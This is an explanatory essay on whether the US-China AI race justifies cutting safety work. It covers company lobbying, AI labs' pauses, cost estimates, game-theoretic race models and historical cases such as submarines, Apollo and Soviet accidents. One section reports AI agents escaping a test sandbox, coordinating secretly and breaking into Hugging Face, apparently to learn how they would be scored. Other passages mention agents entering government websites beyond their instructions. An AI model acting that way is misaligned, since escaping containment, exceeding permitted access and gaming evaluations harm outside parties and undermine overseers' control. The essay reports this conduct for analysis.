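In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was under pressure from the US Senate over a data scandal. He warned the senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition, Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects this and many later examples. (Transformer's main funder concentrates on global catastrophic risks, so it is not neutral about AI regulation.)

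The China argument was used most clearly against safety spending in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly on the grounds that it regulated models by their size rather than by how people used them, so it is hard to show that the China argument decided the outcome. A year later California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest companies to publish their safety policies.

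Companies use the same argument to ask for money and favours. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks). He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

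Anthropic uses the China argument mainly to support slowing China down. Its representative told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Anthropic also refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based. It would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but restricting a rival does not require the leader to give up any safety work.

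### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure.

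This closely resembles the race argument, but the rivals are other AI developers, and the nearest are American. The company has kept a conditional version of the promise. According to The Decoder, it says it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The reasoning has some merit, because if Anthropic had stopped in 2026, OpenAI and Google would probably have continued, and the public would have faced much the same risk. But any company can say this about its competitors, and if they all do, nobody stops. A unilateral pledge was also some evidence that at least one company expected to be able to withstand a pause.

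On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the dropped pledge. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all want Anthropic to keep its pledge.

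Anthropic's own filing supports part of the accusation. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the company's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, carrying out long computer tasks by themselves, in a "sandbox" meant to isolate them. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

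Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. It was a near miss if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is right that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company made these changes within months, which suggests that it could have had better containment before July. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. There is no public record of anyone at OpenAI refusing stronger containment because of China.

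### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause came in August, because of the break-in and the 7 August test results for an unreleased model, Astra. After those results, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the models it was about to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, also reports a new monitoring system for the riskiest work, whose cost OpenAI said it would not pass on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

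The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company had disclosed other cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, some by getting into government websites. On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

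The same day, the company argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. It would like this documentation to grow into a "safety case", the structured argument about risk that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes that standard as aspirational.

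OpenAI had another reason to be relaxed about slowing down. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Computing power that is not training a new model can serve paying customers, so a pause costs less than it appears to. But saving computing power is unlikely to have been OpenAI's only motive, because that would have given it little reason to publicise that its agents had broken into government websites.

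### A thousandth, one per cent or more

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of proposed AI safety laws in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He started from two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, that already did the kind of testing the laws would require. He guessed that their yearly budgets were $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company that had to pay higher salaries. Training OpenAI's next big model would cost perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

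The stronger objection is that money is the wrong measure. People who had worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay. They suggested raising the total tenfold, to 1% of the cost of training, which is $250 million to $750 million on Alexander's figures. Alexander thought the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

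This can be turned into time. Alexander credited the United States with ten times as much computing power as China, and thought this was worth a lead of one to two years. Suppose that each multiplication of computing power by the same factor takes the same time. If safety work multiplies the cost of training by *c*, then

share of the lead lost = log *c* / log 10.

The table applies this to Alexander's figures, to the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August, and to the sale of advanced American chips to China, a policy Alexander thought far more damaging than any safety law.

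| Change | American advantage in computing power | Time lost from a lead of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits that add 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Monitoring that adds 20% to everything | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| Chip sales to China | about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The figure in the second row is too high for OpenAI, because the 20% applies only to the work that the system monitors. But it shows how quickly Alexander's cost estimate became outdated. The estimate covered tests of finished models, and by August 2026 OpenAI had decided that it also needed to monitor its models during training.

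Staff time is expensive too. Zuckerberg had offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion, 40 times Alexander's whole allowance for testing. Few researchers cost nearly that much, but a company that moves good ones to safety gives up the other work they would have done.

The September pause lasted 11 days. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends about $1 billion in that time, again 40 times the testing estimate. This figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI has grown since then but much of the company kept working during the pause. The August and September pauses together lasted 25 days. The people inside the companies were right that delay costs much more than testing.

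Those 25 days do not measure how much of its lead the United States lost, because a national lead belongs to whichever American company is in front, and Anthropic had kept training through August. OpenAI itself does not seem to have fallen far behind. In November its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Anthropic's best on an index that combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The pauses are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if every American company stopped at once.

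A company can also take computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In Gan's baseline, doing this early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic starting assumptions. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point.

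These percentages depend on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. The model also takes the supply of computing power as given, although a company that turns customers away has less money to buy more computing power. Gan's distinction still matters for the race argument, which assumes that any resources devoted to safety reduce the lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

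The United States leads China by more in computing power than in models. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten cited a forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Anthropic also calls the democracies' lead in computing power "substantial". Yet by December 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

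Copying may be part of the explanation. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, or steal the models and methods. If so, faster American progress also helps China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because there would be less to copy. This is plausible, but it would stop being true if Chinese companies caught up or learned to improve their models without American help.

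It is also doubtful that the Chinese government is trying to win the race that Americans describe. Transformer notes that China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore" paths to AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a crash programme would require. Funding in China is also much smaller. Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its public share offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

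Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. In September 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that an agent running on the company's own model had done most of the two-week job of moving a new model onto Chinese-made chips. 吕 reports that Tang thought fully self-improving AI was still far off but that the cycle of self-improvement had begun. Alexander's 2025 claim that the Chinese "don't really believe" in self-improving AI now looks weaker.

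China does some safety work too. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, although the assessments are largely about political content. Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, specialises in AI safety. Astral Codex Ten points out that people in China are also debating whether the country can pursue safety without losing to America. There is even less information about Chinese companies' safety spending than about American companies' spending.

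Talk of a race can weaken the advocates of caution in that debate. In July 2025 the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in AI while an AI conference was under way in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer warns that the idea of a race could be self-fulfilling. A developer that skips security work to save time also makes it easier for a rival to steal its models. SB 53, a law that safety advocates wanted, requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft.

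### Amodei's pacing proposal

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace the frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic estimated that by August its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he asked every company to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

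In 2023, Amodei thought, a pause would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 they could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers had something to study. An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would not mean halting training. The proposal has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

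1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models. Amodei compares this with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
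3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. If the evaluators can publish what they find, this would be the closest thing to independent oversight that a leading AI company has accepted. The first step takes little time, but the second would slow development, and Mowshowitz reads the share filing as confirming that Anthropic will not take it alone.

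Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That is hard to reconcile with a slowdown of a year or two, because American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones. Larsen and Dean expect that a strict cap on capability research starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion of self-improvement by about a year, which is also longer than the American lead. For the United States to slow down that much and stay ahead, China would have to slow down as well, by agreement, through lack of chips or because it had less to copy. The race argument is much stronger against a slowdown of this length than against spending $25 million on testing.

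Supporters of a large lead over China also cite safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the lead to "buy more time to manage risks". On this view, the country could later give up some of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner had suggested in 2024. Amodei is in effect proposing to give up some of it now, while Anthropic asks Washington for chip controls to extend it.

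### Replies from Altman, Huang and Trump

At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui. By the end of the month, he had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's September pause went further than anything Anthropic had done by then, though it followed failures at OpenAI itself.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on and would sell fewer if the industry slowed down. Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in a promise to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Under that promise, each company judges itself, whereas Amodei wants outsiders inside the companies. Nvidia also opposes the chip controls that Anthropic relies on to keep China behind. It has called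 them "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

President Trump's statements on AI risk and regulation varied. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The condition about China is a mild form of the race argument. Taken literally, it would allow a good deal of safety work, since the United States is ahead.

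Without government support, companies have looked for limits that each can adopt on its own. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would set a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Pachocki's limits would also rely on each company's own promise to stop, much like the one Anthropic withdrew in February.

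## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AI companies decide how much to spend on safety while their rivals are close, as shipyards, space agencies and weapons laboratories did before them. The table compares the cases on the same three questions. In the first column, "no" means the available records show nobody using a rival's progress as a reason against a safety measure. "Unclear" means the important records are closed or missing. Apollo 1 is a "no" because Kennedy used the race argument to ask for speed, not to oppose any precaution.

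| Case | Race argument made? | Safety cut or deferred? | Harm from what was missing? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1944–49, with the Green Run | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Ignorance about iodine |
| Mayak, 1948–57 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Poor waste management |
| Older American warheads, 1968–90 | No | Yes | No | Pride, and faith that new weapons would replace them |
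| K-19, 1961 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Poor workmanship |
| Thresher, 1963 | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary pressure to get a ship out of the yard |
| SUBSAFE, from 1963 | No | No | No | Publicity after the sinking |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | No | Unclear | Yes | Nobody classed the test as hazardous |
| Apollo after the fire | No | No | No | Publicity, and a rival that had also stopped |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Political anniversaries |
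| Shuttle safety staff, 1970–86 | No | Yes | Unclear | Thrift, and a belief that flights were routine |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | A mistake in a badly sited plant |
| American biodefence laboratories, from 2001 | No | Yes | No | No agency responsible for the total |
| Artemis, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes | No | The wish for a smaller government |
| Federal AI testing, from 2025 | Yes | No | No | Dislike of regulation |
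| AI companies, 2023–26 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Commercial competition at home |

No case has a "yes" in all three columns. Mayak, K-19 and Soyuz 1 come closest, but they lack a document in which somebody in charge makes the argument. All four "unclear" answers in the first column are Soviet, so they may reflect closed archives more than anything about Soviet officials. In the four cases where people made the argument, nobody has yet shown that serious harm followed, but three of those cases are only a few years old.

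Safety spending fell or slipped in ten of the fifteen rows. In four of those ten, the decision-makers apparently did not use the race argument.

### Deferral, replacement and publicity

Open refusals of safety measures are rare. Sandia's managers refused to back a retrofit in 1974, and White House staff turned down a single overseer for biodefence laboratories in 2009. More often, officials agreed that safety work was desirable but postponed it. The Pentagon endorsed safer warheads in principle, Hanford stored its waste to deal with later, and the Navy waited to refit its submarines until they came due for overhaul. Deferral can be reasonable, as it was with Orion's heat shield.

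Organisations also tend to fit safety devices to new equipment before old equipment, which needs them most, as the nuclear laboratories did with warheads.

Reform usually followed an accident the public knew about. The Navy and NASA changed their rules within months of losing Thresher and the Apollo 1 crew, while the Soviet government hid the accidents on K-19 and at Sverdlovsk and made no comparable reforms. Hanford was an exception and cleaned up its chimneys after an expert review. The review probably worked because the fix was simple and the commission had the money.

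Secrecy makes a cut to safety spending look less harmful than it is, because the people it harms do not know about it and cannot object. This was true both near Hanford and along the Techa River. AI companies are more open about their accidents than about their safety spending.

### A race between two teams

Economists and political scientists have tried to work out when competitors will give up safety for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out one of the simplest models. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and

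score = capability − safety.

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

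Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.2, team B has 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.6. B can then win by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.7. B gains by doing this because it gets nothing if A wins, but has a 30% chance of success if it undercuts A. A has to respond by cutting its own safety until it reaches 0.2, the gap between the two capabilities. A's score is then 1.0, which B cannot beat even with no precautions, so A wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

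If the gap were 0.8, A could stay at a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster would be only 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The least careful team can win if its rival fails to respond, but once both have adjusted, the more capable team wins. The weaker team raises the risk of disaster by making the leader less careful.

The model's most surprising result is about information. These are the average chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive:

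| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability expects to win half of all two-team races, so it has a lot to lose by being careless. A team that knows only that it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes more risk. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. A leader is more careful when it knows its rival is far behind, but with these numbers the gap is small enough to cause some risk in three out of four races.

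### Luck, repeated moves and common rules

In that model the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a lead in the score raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 88% of the time at 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change who wins.

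Luck also affects whether openness makes a race more dangerous. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, letting both states see each other's capability increases the danger only when decisiveness, or how much a small lead is worth, is above about 6. Below that, openness makes the race safer, because states that can see they are far apart compete less. An official deciding whether to publish a rival's progress therefore has to judge how much a small lead is worth, which is one of the main disputes about AI.

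In both models, each side chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, two companies can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both companies' profits. Both companies race if the danger is low. If it is high, the leader paces itself even if no government or contract requires it. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

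For example, suppose that racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing company. Both companies then do better by pacing together if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Even then, they may race if each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but they model a single choice, where information helps the leader calculate how much safety to give up. When companies choose repeatedly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, information lets each side see that the other is keeping its word.

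*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It assumes that a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, so the harm cancels out when a country decides whether to wait, and even the prospect of enormous harm restrains no one. This holds only if waiting does not reduce the country's own chance of suffering the catastrophe. A leader that can make the world safer by slowing down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, has a selfish reason to slow down.

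*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that industry-wide rules work much better than one company's restraint. In its analysis, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research lengthens that period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

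The model also covers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects it to lower risk somewhat without slowing anyone down.

There is little experimental evidence for any of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves built up a risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference in how careful people were when the maximum was 60% and when it was 90%.

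In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player's next move would be unsafe. The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can harm people outside the race.

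### Which cases fit

The Soviet cases best fit the pattern of giving up safety to compete. Mayak, K-19 and Soyuz 1 all belonged to programmes that were behind, and a side that knows it is behind has the strongest reason to take risks. The Trident II warhead also fits, because the Navy gave up a safer explosive for range and power.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with four historical cases, which fit it only loosely. They count the American missile build-up of the 1950s as a high-risk race because the United States wrongly thought it was behind, but the risk they describe is a fast build-up, and they do not show that anyone cut safety. They also mention the Challenger disaster as a tragedy of the space race, although it happened long after that race ended.

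The models fit SUBSAFE and Apollo after the fire badly. The Navy and NASA both spent much more on safety while the rivalry continued. The models can explain part of this, because a leader with a large gap can take more care, and the United States was ahead in the quality of its submarines and probably in the Moon race. But the increases followed accidents in April 1963 and January 1967 that taught people the danger was greater than they had thought, not a sudden widening of the gap. The models leave out this kind of learning because they assume that a disaster ends the race.

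The models also assume that safety always reduces performance, which was not true of SUBSAFE. They mostly leave out the size of the budget. Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's resources as given, whereas the Moon race multiplied NASA's budget.

None of the models explains much about the old warheads, the shuttle or the biodefence laboratories. Thrift, pride and divided responsibility explain more in those cases.

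### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In most of the models, states or companies respond to how close they think their rival is. American officials made two famous mistakes about this in the 1950s. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the first to a 1955 air display in Moscow. The Soviets flew what seem to have been the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and assumed the total could be up to 40.

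A national intelligence estimate in March 1956 then forecast the Soviet fleet for mid-1959. The missile gap followed, and its numbers were further out:

| American estimate | Estimated | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956, bombers in mid-1959 | 400 Bison and 300 Bear | Fewer than 100 Bison ever built, about 100 Bear in service |
| 1959, long-range missile launchers in mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4, apart from the test range |
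| June 1961, launchers in mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4, apart from the test range |
| September 1961, launchers at that time | 10–25 | 4, apart from the test range |
| September 1961, launchers in mid-1963 | 75–125 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), another intelligence estimate, says the Soviets deployed their first long-range missile at only four launchers. The 1959 missile forecast was therefore 35 to 50 times too high, and the bomber forecast was at least three times too high.

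The air display was only part of the problem, because the Americans also overestimated how many bombers the Soviets would choose to build. The 1956 analysts admitted that they had too little intelligence data to forecast the size of the bomber force as confidently as they wanted. They therefore relied partly on judgement, reasoning that Soviet leaders would regard a stronger force for attacking America as "mandatory" and would have to rely on aircraft. The leaders did want such a force, but they decided to wait for missiles, and then for a less cumbersome missile.

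Institutional interest probably made the overestimates worse. Arms Control Wonk (2012) points out that air power supporters were already warning of a bomber gap in 1948, seven years before the display. The Air Force also dissented from the low missile estimate of September 1961. It thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, more than twice the number in the later estimate.

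Better evidence largely solved the problem. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) attributes the sharp cut in the September estimate to "new information", and its forecast for two years ahead was about right. President Kennedy learned in 1961 that the missile gap was a myth, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The next year he was pressing NASA to beat the Soviet Union to a Moon landing, although the Soviets did not yet have a landing programme.

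There is no direct evidence that either false gap led anyone to cut safety. The armed bombers that crashed at Palomares and Thule were in the air because of fear of a surprise attack, but the flights continued for more than six years after the missile gap closed.

American officials have also underestimated their rivals. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and Sputnik surprised them in 1957. So claims about a rival are not always exaggerated. It may be useful to ask whether a claim rests on something counted or on a guess about what the rival wants.

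Chinese AI capabilities are easier to assess than missiles were to count, because American testers can download many of the models and measure them, but intentions are no easier to judge. A US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. Mateusz reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking a decisive advantage in the same way.

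### The races nobody writes about

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Suppose that 100 hurried programmes have ten disasters between them, and that 100 careful ones also have ten. Anyone who studied only the ten hurried disasters would find haste in every report, although haste had made no difference. Learning whether haste is dangerous also requires studying hurried programmes that ended well, which few people do. Two of these programmes, the Chicago reactor and Apollo 8, are famous for other reasons.

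Some disasters are also missing from the record. The Soviet government hid the reactor accident on the submarine K-19 and the Mayak explosion for about three decades, and it may have hidden others that nobody has found. The successes of safety work are even harder to document, because nobody can identify the sailors who would have drowned without SUBSAFE.

Comparisons within one organisation are less affected by this problem. The US Navy lost fewer submarines after it created SUBSAFE, Hanford cut its emissions while it made more plutonium, and the Air Force and the Navy chose different explosives for warheads during the same rivalry. These comparisons show that safety spending can help and that rivalry doesn't determine how much people spend, but not how often haste leads to disaster.

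### How AI is different

Private companies build frontier AI, and the rival they worry about most may be another American company. A government can order its own shipyards to follow a common rule, but it has to legislate or negotiate to get OpenAI and Google to follow one. However, customers can leave an AI company and a state can sue it, which are pressures that Hanford's managers never faced.

AI could also have many more competitors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Very few of them can afford to build a frontier model. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, going from two well-matched teams to five raises the danger a good deal, and cheaper methods could let more teams build frontier systems.

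Companies also replace their leading AI models within months, whereas some old warheads stayed on alert for many years after Sandia's warning. This faster turnover makes it easier to put a safety measure into the next model, but gives testers less time to examine the current one.

The government had to pay to retrofit warheads one by one, but a company that has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests can run a million copies with the same training. Every copy also has the same faults, and a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Theft can also wipe out a lead. Abiri cites RAND research on how thieves who steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can use the model themselves.

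The most important difference is how far the harm might spread. K-19's accident killed members of its own crew, and even Mayak's pollution stayed mainly in one region. Other people could learn from these accidents and carry on. Many of the people building AI fear that an AI accident could do permanent damage worldwide, in which case reform after a visible accident might come too late. The race models were written for that kind of disaster, which is partly why they fit the older cases badly and may fit AI better.

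This is still a forecast. The AI accidents so far, such as the Hugging Face break-in, have been limited, and OpenAI tightened its containment afterwards. If that pattern continues, AI will look more like the submarine case, with small accidents that lead to better rules.

It also matters whether safety work slows AI down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that countries in a race will push safety down to the minimum if alignment slows progress. But some safety work speeds progress up, because customers want a model that follows instructions and does not delete their files. Just as the Navy had a military reason to pay for SUBSAFE, companies have a commercial reason to pay for that work. They have much less reason to pay for slow tests of rare dangers. Sometimes a trait is both useful and dangerous, like the persistence of GPT-6.1 Astra.

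### Racing carefully or agreeing on limits

The Moon race is the best historical argument for racing carefully, because the United States stopped to rebuild its spacecraft and still won. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that an AI frontrunner may be able to pause "from a position of strength", while the country behind is tempted to cut corners. This fits Aschenbrenner's idea of building a lead and then using some of that time to work on safety.

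A leader can pause for safety and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the pause, and American AI models are only months ahead. The leader must also want to pause. NASA did so because three astronauts had died in a highly publicised accident, and nobody would choose to wait for a comparable disaster before pausing AI development.

The same episode can support the case for agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped flying crews after their accidents in 1967, and they resumed at almost the same time. They hadn't negotiated this, but it shows that a pause is much less of a disadvantage when the rival pauses too. In Gan's model, the same is true of companies.

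Some limits have also held because countries agreed to them. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* describes how such a pact can be self-enforcing, with the lagging country staying out of one technology while the leader shares others. This may be harder to arrange with China, which is much closer to the lead in AI than most countries that renounced nuclear weapons were to building them.

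The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical argument against relying on a treaty. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, and the convention had no inspections that might have exposed the programme. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since companies and governments can train models in private for months before anyone outside sees them. Checking compliance would require inspections inside the laboratories, which a country that believes it is in a race will be reluctant to allow.
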